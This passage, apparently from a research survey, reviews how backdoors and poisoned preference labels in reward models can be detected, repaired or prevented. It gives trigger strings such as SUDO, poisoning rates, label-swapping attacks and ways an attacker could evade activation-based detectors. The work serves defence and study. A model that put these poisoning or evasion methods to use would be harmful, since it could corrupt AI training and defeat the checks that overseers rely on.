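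Comparing a reward model's rankings with those of a reference model can miss a backdoor that both models share. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that many public reward models share a base model or training data, so the reference may contain the same poison. The two rankings would then agree.

A clean reference can also raise false alarms if it was trained differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports this problem with a detector that compares models' weights rather than their rankings. The detector's published false-alarm rate came from models trained with a single recipe. When the researchers trained two clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, both scored 5–6% above the alarm threshold. After they rescaled the weight changes to a common size, none of the six clean models in that test set off the alarm.

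Rankings probably have the same weakness, because two clean reward models trained on different data will disagree about many things. A sensible auditor would use several clean reference models, measure how much they differ from one another on the same candidates, and suspect a backdoor only if the model under inspection falls well outside that range. Even then, the cause might be annotators who happened to like Coca-Cola. The auditor can't tell from scores alone whether someone planted the preference deliberately, and needs the training pairs and some record of where they came from.

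### Scoring with and without a trigger

When the trigger is in the prompt, the auditor can run a cleaner experiment that needs no separate reference model. The auditor uses the same reward model to score the same candidates twice, once with the original prompt and once with the suspected trigger added, and compares the two rankings.

Rando and Tramèr plotted each test pair as a point, using the harmless answer's lead over the harmful one without the trigger on the horizontal axis and its lead with the trigger on the vertical axis. They call these leads margins. A point at the lower right is a pair that the model ranks correctly only without the trigger. The points rise from lower left to upper right for a clean reward model and fall from upper left to lower right for a poisoned one, and more poisoning makes this negative correlation stronger.

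The invented numbers below illustrate the pattern with four pairs. The last column adds a case in which the trigger lowers every lead by 2, a change the correlation would not detect.

| Pair | Lead without trigger | With it, clean model | With it, reversing backdoor | With it, fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
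| 4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −2.8 |
| Correlation with first column | | 0.99 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs that change order | | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The fixed penalty has a perfect positive correlation, yet it makes the harmful answer win in two pairs where it had lost, so an auditor should also count the pairs that change order. Rando and Tramèr coloured their points by whether the order changed. They also rescaled both axes, which makes the slope easier to see but can hide a uniform shift.

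For a longer list of candidates, Kendall's tau measures how much the order changes. It equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that change order, so it is 1 for an unchanged ranking and −1 for a fully reversed one. By the estimates given earlier, the trigger reversed about 65% of rankings in the 7B model with 212 poisoned pairs and 97% with 4,253. If it reversed the same shares of pairs within a list of candidates, tau would be about −0.3 and −0.94. Either value should stand out, since adding SUDO to the prompt changed the clean model's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

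The candidates have to differ in the trait that the trigger affects. If the language model refuses every harmful request, the trigger has little to reverse in a list of 32 refusals, and the auditor would do better to use pairs from an existing preference dataset. The trigger's position may also matter. Rando and Tramèr put theirs at the end of the prompt, but an auditor who suspects a word may not know where to put it.

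A ranking can also change without a backdoor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* calls a reward model unstable when its preference flips even though the answers keep the same meaning. The paper produces such flips with SUDO-style triggers, but also by rewording a few influential words, or by adding a reassuring sentence to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. The last two methods require no poisoning, but they alter the answers, while a trigger alters only the prompt. The auditor should also try neutral strings of similar length in the same place to see whether the suspected trigger's effect is unusual.

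### When nobody knows what to look for

The methods so far require the auditor to have a particular property or word in mind. An auditor who doesn't can test a long list of phrases, but some innocent ones will look suspicious by chance. Testing 10,000 innocent phrases at the 5% significance level yields about 500 false alarms.

A stricter threshold can limit these false alarms with little loss of sensitivity. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, the auditor can require a p-value of at most 0.05/10,000, or 1 in 200,000, for each of the 10,000 properties. If each property is tested on 50 prompts, with 2 marked candidates out of 32, a marked candidate must then rank first on at least 14 prompts instead of 7. A backdoor that puts a marked candidate first on 40 prompts would still be detected. Alternatively, the auditor can retest the 500 properties that raised alarms on fresh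 prompts, which should leave about 25, and then retest those.

Neither method removes real preferences that no attacker planted, because those show up again on fresh prompts. An auditor who searches for anything odd will find such preferences in most reward models. For example, *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method that explains a reward model's choices in words, produced six candidate shortcuts from only 50 pairs of answers scored by an ordinary reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. These included padding, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

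Open-ended searches may also report preferences that don't exist. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers planted a hidden preference in language models, such as a liking for owls or for Fanta, and had an automated auditor question them. In about 25% of the sessions, the auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy, which nobody had planted, and in about 60% of those sessions it reported nothing else. An auditor that raised the alarm whenever any of ten independent sessions found this bias would do so 94% of the time. The researchers therefore counted how many sessions recovered the same preference. That helps, but the nuclear bias also recurred across sessions. These were audits of language models, and a search through a reward model's scores may go wrong in other ways.

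The larger difficulty is that the list has to include the true trigger. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows more than 10^22 strings of five tokens and more than 10^67 of fifteen. These are too many to test, so a search needs some way to narrow down the candidates.

### Searches for hidden triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest to find the triggers in five chat models based on LLaMA-2 7B. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the preference data, or roughly 10,500 of 42,000 pairs, with a different trigger for each model. They chose this share, five times what had been enough in the original attack, to make the backdoors strong.

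Participants in the contest looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made a poisoned policy's answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. Participants did not have to inspect the rankings of a poisoned reward model.

Twelve teams sent in valid entries. The table gives the average reward on the private test questions for the top two.

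| Model | No trigger | True trigger | Team TML | Krystof Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

Mitka found one trigger exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice", model 4) and missed another by one exclamation mark. The report describes no other exact matches.

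Both leading entries relied on comparing several related models, which Rando and colleagues acknowledge an auditor is unlikely to have in practice. All five models came from the same base model, and each had its own trigger, so a trigger's tokens had moved unusually far in one model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network) compared with the other four. For four of the models, this let TML cut the 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 before searching at random for strings that lowered the reward. Mitka also used the organisers' hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Once the comparison had turned up "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", the rest was not so hard to guess.

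The third-placed team, Cod, did not use the comparison. It searched for strings with a genetic algorithm, selecting them mostly by how probable they made harmful replies, which is quicker to compute than the reward. It then used the reward to choose among the results. Its guesses for models 1 and 2 were not close to the exact triggers, but its strings still brought the average reward on four of the models well below zero.

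A string that breaks a model's safety training may be the attacker's trigger, or it may be a jailbreak, a weakness that nobody planted. Finding such a string therefore doesn't by itself prove that a backdoor exists. On model 4, TML's string produced more harmful answers than the true trigger and shared no tokens with it.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, used the same five models and came nearer to a test on rankings. They computed an implicit reward from each policy,

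implicit reward = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π is the poisoned policy and π_ref is the original Llama 2 7B. The idea follows from the formula given earlier for the policy at the PPO optimum. Taking logarithms there recovers the reward, up to a scale and a constant that cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared. So even when the reward model is unavailable, the policy shows roughly what training rewarded.

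They then counted how often the harmful answer had the higher implicit reward:

| Text added to the prompt | Harmful answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 20% |
| Triggers of the other four models | about 40% |
| The model's own trigger | about 99% |

The contrast is large, but the set-up made a large contrast more likely. The researchers already knew the triggers, so they didn't have to search for them. They also produced the harmful answers by running each model with its own trigger. A model's own answers have a positive implicit reward, on average, under the prompt that produced them, because that average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and can't be negative. The harmful answers therefore had an advantage in the last row only. A fairer test would use harmful answers from another source.

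The middle row gives a rough idea of the risk of false alarms. Strings other than the model's trigger doubled the rate of wrong rankings on average, and in some models certain strings raised it above 50%, so a detection threshold would have to be well above that.

In the most systematic later search, which did not use rewards, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 language models with backdoors, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (*ToxScreen*). Their simplest method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the true trigger, into about 150 prompts. It then ranked these candidates by attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the model misbehaved in the way the auditor feared.

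The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This is probably the best such a search could do, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every string at the position used in training. Methods that built a string from scratch using gradients never recovered a trigger and found general jailbreaks instead.

Most of the difficulty in identifying the trigger came from other strings that also changed the model's behavior. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, the true trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also changed the verdict. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. A stricter significance threshold would not have helped, because the wrong strings had real effects. Hughes and colleagues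 point out that a model so easy to break is suspicious in itself, even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

Backdoors that respond to a concept are easier to trigger than those that need an exact phrase, but their triggers are harder to identify. One model that had learned to misbehave at various references to Joe Biden also did so up to 97% of the time when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. An auditor could find this backdoor without the exact phrase, but might mistake Trump or Obama for the intended trigger.

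### Missing detection rates

Reward models should be easier to search for backdoors than chat models in one respect, because the auditor can score existing answers without generating new ones. Testing 10,000 possible trigger phrases on 200 pairs of answers takes about 4 million scores. A limited literature search found no study that tested phrases this way, and none that measured detection or false-alarm rates from the rankings of candidate answers.

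Baumgärtner and colleagues used their maps to explain why some attacks succeeded and others failed, not to detect backdoors. They had poisoned the mapped reward models themselves, so they already knew the target and the tone. Because they mapped only poisoned models, the maps don't show how often a clean one would produce a similar cluster.

The closest published figures come from Duan and colleagues, who attacked image reward models and used reward scores to look for poisoned pairs in the training data. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the better of their two methods caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs. The other, which used the difference between the two images' scores, caught 4.5%, slightly worse than flagging pairs at random. But judging a reward model is much easier than judging a single pair, because an auditor can detect a small tendency by combining results from hundreds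 of prompts.

A negative result would also apply only to the language model that wrote the candidates. The SHP reward model meant to favour criticism of Shell responded to critical answers from PaLM 2 but not reliably to those from FLAN-T5 XXL. An auditor who tested it with FLAN-T5 XXL might have passed it, and a developer could then have downloaded it to rank answers from a model that writes more like PaLM 2.

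Measuring detection rates would require a blind trial, in which auditors receive a mixture of clean and poisoned reward models without knowing which is which. Rando and Tramèr have released their poisoned reward models, which could serve as some of the poisoned models in the trial. The clean models would need to come from more than one training recipe, or the false-alarm rate would look lower than it is.

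## Other ways to detect, repair or prevent a backdoor

A ranking test needs only a reward model's scores. Developers who also have the training data or the network's weights can look for a backdoor in other ways and make one harder to plant.

### Filtering the preference data

An obvious first step is to remove training pairs that look unusual. Baumgärtner and colleagues designed their poisoned answers to pass such a check. They discarded any of PaLM 2's variations that were more than 1.5 times as long as the original, then measured how similar each variation was to its original in meaning and wording. Both similarities were high, so they concluded, without testing a filter, that anomaly detection and clustering could not easily remove the poisoned answers.

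Other results in the paper suggest that the poison was not so well hidden. The researchers also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare word use, where zero means no difference. On HH-RLHF, it was 0.15 between preferred and rejected answers and 0.27 between preferred and poisoned ones. On SHP, the figures were 0.11 and 0.32. Each poisoned answer resembled its original, but the poisoned answers as a group used noticeably different words. One difference is the target's name, which appears in all 2,000 poisoned pairs added to HH-RLHF. A developer who counted names would probably notice that more than 4% of the pairs mentioned Coca-Cola.

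A simpler check, searching for repeated prompts, should also find the poisoned pairs in HH-RLHF. The 43,835 original pairs each have a different prompt, and the poisoned pairs reuse those prompts. The search would not work on SHP, where a prompt already has about nine pairs on average, or against an attacker who writes new prompts.

Developers could instead train a reward model on data they trust and discard every pair whose label it contradicts. In *Best-of-Venom*, this filter would leave more than half of the poisoned pairs in place. On SHP test pairs, a clean model agreed with 72.6% of the honest labels and 79.9% of the labels that put a poisoned answer above a rejected one. If the model's agreement rates on test pairs hold for the training pairs, the filter would keep about 2,100 of the 3,500 poisoned pairs and discard more than a quarter of the honest ones. Poisoned pairs would fall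 only from 1.0% to 0.8% of the data. On HH-RLHF, about 1,040 of the 2,000 poisoned pairs would remain, and their share would fall from 4.6% to 3.3%.

A filter that looks for pairs the poisoned model fits badly would probably do worse. After poisoning, the reward models ranked poisoned answers above rejected ones in 91.4% of test pairs on HH-RLHF and 94.7% on SHP, but agreed with only about 72% of ordinary labels, so the filter would mostly flag honestly labeled pairs.

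When an attacker only swaps labels, the text gives nothing away, because both answers are genuine. Wu and colleagues tried four existing defences against their label-swapping attacks:

- **Spectral outlier removal** represents each pair as a list of numbers and discards pairs that lie unusually far from the rest.
- **Meta-Sift** also looks for suspicious examples to remove, but has to train and evaluate models repeatedly to find them.
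- **High-loss removal** trains a reward model, discards the pairs that fit it worst and trains again.
- **ALIBI** adds random noise to the labels, which limits the influence of any one label, and then corrects for the noise statistically.

On the chatbot safety dataset, with 0.3% of the labels swapped (about 90 pairs), the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every defence the researchers tested. They did not test Meta-Sift on this dataset because it needed too much computation. High-loss removal failed even though the researchers gave it the number of labels the attacker could swap and let it discard 1.5 times as many pairs. ALIBI limits the influence of single labels, but this attack swapped many pairs containing near-copies of the same answer, which probably reinforced one another.

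ALIBI helped more in other settings. For product recommendations with 10% of the labels swapped, it cut the success rate for promoting a target item from 100% to about 60%, and the rate for demoting one to about 40%. At 60%, the promoted item still ranks above the middle. ALIBI also weakened the attack on two of three simulated robots. The other defences had little effect on the attacks in either setting, and no defence worked consistently.

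### Detecting a trigger inside the network

Anyone with a reward model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. These are hard to interpret because each number usually reflects several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the list of activations h into a much longer list z, then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original from z. Training minimises

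‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z and λ sets its weight. This second term pushes most entries of z to zero, so any one text activates only a few of them. The entries are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a refusal.

In May 2026, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* applied this method to the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned at a rate of 10% (4,253 pairs). Adding SUDO to the prompt reversed the model's ranking of 92.5% of the HH-RLHF pairs it had ranked correctly. Although the attack had been trained on harmfulness, the trigger also reversed 96.9% of the correctly ranked pairs from TruthfulQA, a test in which the better answer is the true one.

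The researchers averaged the features over each answer, took the difference between the two answers in a pair, and trained a small classifier to tell reversed pairs from normal ones. They used 70% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 54.3% | 88.7% |
| Sparse features | 92.7% | 99.3% |

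The features are computed from the raw activations, so they cannot contain extra information. They only make the trigger's effect easier for a small classifier to learn.

The gap on HH-RLHF may be partly an artefact. A third classifier, trained on another compressed version of the raw activations, was right 34.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. This could happen if the normal version of a pair was in the training set and the triggered version in the test set, because a classifier that had memorised the pair would give the wrong answer. The same problem could have lowered the score for raw activations.

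A more serious limitation is that the classifier learned from pairs containing SUDO and was tested on other pairs containing SUDO. A developer who knows the trigger can search prompts for it. The method would be much more useful if it recognised triggers absent from its training examples, but the study did not test this.

It did test two other kinds of unfamiliar input on an unpoisoned Skywork reward model. One classifier had learned to detect phrases appended to the answers that reverse a ranking, such as a false safety warning. Its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% on phrases with different vocabulary. The accuracy of another, which had learned to detect rewordings that reverse a ranking, fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording. Some of what the classifiers learn evidently carries over, but a new phrase of the same type is a much smaller change than an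 unknown trigger.

### Repairing the scores

The same study tried two ways to undo the reversal without retraining the reward model. Feature steering compares activations with and without the trigger, finds the 200 features (out of 16,384) that increase most when the trigger is present, and reduces them to nearly zero. The rest of the network then computes the score as usual. Residual correction leaves the network unchanged and adds a correction to each score, using a learned function of the features.

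| Method | Reversed pairs restored, HH-RLHF | Reversed pairs restored, TruthfulQA | Normal rankings kept, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature steering | 95.1% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Steering with 200 random features | 14.1% | – | 95.8% |
| Steering with raw activations | 0.8% | 2.0% | 98.1% |
| Residual correction | 21.3% | 91.5% | 97.7% |

The random features are a useful control because they show that the repair depends on which features are switched off, not just on disturbing the network.

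The toy example of an interaction suggests why residual correction did so badly on HH-RLHF. To undo the backdoor, a correction has to favour harmless answers when the trigger is present and do nothing otherwise. This requires multiplying harmfulness by the presence of the trigger, but residual correction mostly adds separate contributions from the features. Steering instead removes signs of the trigger before later layers can combine them with harmfulness. The correction may have had an easier task on TruthfulQA because all the wrong answers came from two language models and the right ones from the dataset, so it could learn to favour one style of answer.

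Both repairs again relied on examples with the known trigger. A developer with those examples could delete the trigger word from prompts much more easily, and would avoid losing the 4.4% of normal rankings that steering lost.

### Finding influential pairs

Sparse features can also help developers find the training pairs that most affect a reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They looked for the features that differed most between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o judge which were related to safety, and kept 32. They used these features to score how strongly each pair taught the model to prefer safe answers.

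Swapping the labels on the highest-scoring pairs tested whether the scores were meaningful. The table shows the 1B model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after 5% of the labels (about 5,100) were swapped.

| Pairs swapped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Selected by reward difference | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Selected by SAFER | 71.8% | 91.3% |

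Swapping 0.5% of the labels (about 510) lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. Such an attack would be hard to notice from general tests, because accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall.

As a defence, Shi and colleagues instead removed the lowest-scoring pairs. Removing 4% of the data (about 4,100 pairs) raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the 1B model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the 3B model. These gains are small, and part of the improvement could be chance, since removing pairs at random gave the 1B model accuracies between 91.2% and 93.0%.

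The removal test used ordinary data with no planted poison. SAFER might find the swapped labels in an attack like Rando and Tramèr's, since those pairs mark the more harmful answer as better and should get low scores. It would probably miss praise of Coca-Cola, which is unrelated to safety, unless the developer suspected advertising and chose features to detect it. The features also come from a reward model trained on the suspect data, so a strong enough attack could distort them.

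### Searching without a known trigger

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proposed a search that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It compares the suspect model with a copy that has learned only its ordinary behaviour:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor.
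2. Fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a broad set of other prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the anchor cannot learn the hidden behaviour from them. Large differences should remain on prompts that activate it and, more usefully, on prompts with a similar meaning. One test model had a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter differed by about 6 standard deviations more than the average prompt group, which would give an auditor a good hint.

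The method worked less well for meaningless triggers. Two of the 12 suspects came from the 2024 contest to find hidden triggers. Their activations differed by 65 and 95 standard deviations when the trigger was present, but Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't get closer to an arbitrary string by trying similar prompts. The auditor might notice large differences on harmful requests in general, though two independently trained chatbots also differ on such requests without any backdoor.

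An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In the Harry Potter model, this lowered the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts from 100% to 48% or less. The researchers tried this with only one backdoor.

None of the 12 suspect models was a reward model. The paper's "Reward Modeling" section concerns a language model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The method should in principle work on reward models, since they have activations too, but the auditor would need to compare complete answers as well as prompts. It might work better on attacks like *Best-of-Venom* than on SUDO, because the *Best-of-Venom* backdoors respond to a subject and extend to similar companies. Each audit requires the suspect's weights, a clean anchor and a short fine-tuning run.

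### Separating sources of data

Detecting a backdoor is difficult, so preventing the attack may be easier. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the supervised fine-tuning data. Using separate sources should stop a contributor who can poison only one dataset from corrupting both stages. Their evidence is the re-ranking experiment, in which a clean reward model rarely chose the target's name until most candidates contained it. The PPO experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, described earlier, also support using separate sources, since poisoning only one of the two stages had almost no effect.

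However, separating the two models' training data protects less when the poisoned dataset trains the reward model. If the clean language model happens to write an answer that suits the attacker, best-of-N can still pick it. Separation also requires developers to divide the data they have or pay for more. An attacker who can contribute to both datasets defeats it by promoting the same target in each. Developers could train both models on the same data by accident, since many public collections include HH-RLHF or SHP under another name. They should therefore check for shared pairs, not just different dataset titles.

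### More annotators and more labels

Separate datasets don't help if a malicious annotator labels part of the trusted dataset. Wu and colleagues suggest employing many annotators, limiting each to a small part of the data, and having several people label each pair so that the majority decides.

Voting works well only when honest annotators agree. Suppose the developer assigns annotators at random, and 6% of them are malicious and always choose the worse answer.

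| Honest annotators | Labels per pair | Wrong labels, no attackers | Wrong labels, 6% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the better answer | 1 | 0% | 6% |
| Always choose the better answer | 3 | 0% | 1% |
| Choose the worse answer 30% of the time | 1 | 30% | 34% |
| Choose the worse answer 30% of the time | 3 | 22% | 27% |

In the last two rows, voting reduces the total number of wrong labels, but not the number that attackers add. Attackers' votes often combine with honest mistakes, so they raise the share of wrong labels by about 4 percentage points with one label and 5 with three. A vote should therefore stop a lone annotator who marks plainly harmful answers as better, as in the SUDO attack. It gives much less protection on questions of taste, and none against poisoned answers that honest people prefer.

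Three labels per pair cost three times as much as one. An attacker who controls accounts on several labelling services can still win the vote on a pair if enough of those accounts receive it.

### Several reward models

A developer could train several reward models on different sources and combine their rankings. A limited literature search found no test of this against the backdoors described here, so the case for it rests on argument. In this invented example, only the first of three models is poisoned:

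| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the company | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary answer | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaging the three scores still puts the attacker's answer first, because one very high score outweighs two ordinary ones. The median doesn't depend on how high that score is. The developer would first have to put the scores on a common scale or replace them with ranks, because different reward models use different ranges.

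The models have to learn from different sources or annotators, because splitting one dataset at random spreads the poisoned pairs across all the parts. If 5% of the pairs in Rando and Tramèr's training data were poisoned (about 2,100) and a developer split the data into five random parts, each part would contain about 425 poisoned pairs, which is still 5%. All five models could then learn the same backdoor.

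Taking the median score of reward models trained on separate sources protects against one contaminated dataset or one malicious publisher. It multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring by the number of models, and each model may be less accurate because it sees less data. An attacker who poisons two of three sources controls the median. A single attack can do this if supposedly independent models share data or a base model, which Liu and colleagues found to be common.

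### Training methods that tolerate swapped labels

Some training methods try to limit the damage from wrong labels without identifying them. Most assume that the errors are random, but *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) addresses errors that an attacker chooses.

They analyse DPO for a simple policy that represents every answer by a fixed list of features. Let v be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, and z the policy's current preference for the answer labelled as better, measured relative to the policy's starting point. The pair's gradient, which determines how the pair changes the policy, is β(σ(z) − 1)v. Swapping the label changes the gradient to βσ(z)v, a difference of βv whatever the value of z. Developers can therefore calculate, before training begins, how much damage each possible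 swap could do.

Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs for which a swap would have the largest effect. K is the developer's estimate of the maximum number of labels an attacker could have swapped. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues tested both on SHP with 30% of the labels swapped (48,000 of 160,000). They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the resulting policy differed from one trained on clean data.

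| Attack | DPO | Trim-K | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the pairs with the largest effect | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Steer the policy towards a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

In the second row, all three methods also include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The first result is close to a best case for the defence, because Trim-K removes exactly the pairs that the attacker swapped. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K reduced the difference by only 9%.

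Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far K swaps can change the gradient, but this does not establish that trimming helps, and they note that their theorem does not rank the methods. In ordinary DPO, K swaps can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest effects, divided by the number of pairs. The explicit limit for Trim-K contains the same sum plus two more terms, so it is always larger.

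Trimming also discards good data. When less than 20% of the data is poisoned, trimming could do more harm than the attack, and most of the attacks on reward models described here poisoned 10% or less. If the attacker swaps labels at random, as in the SUDO experiment, removing 5% of the data would remove only about 5% of the poisoned pairs.

The theory covers swapped labels and simple policies. The main experiments used a policy trained on 384 fixed features, not a full language model. The same calculation applies to a reward model that scores fixed features with a weighted sum, but the paper does not test one. Its guarantee also does not cover added pairs like those in *Best-of-Venom*. An attacker with access to several sources could swap more than K labels in total, and a developer who raises K to allow for this has to discard more honest data.
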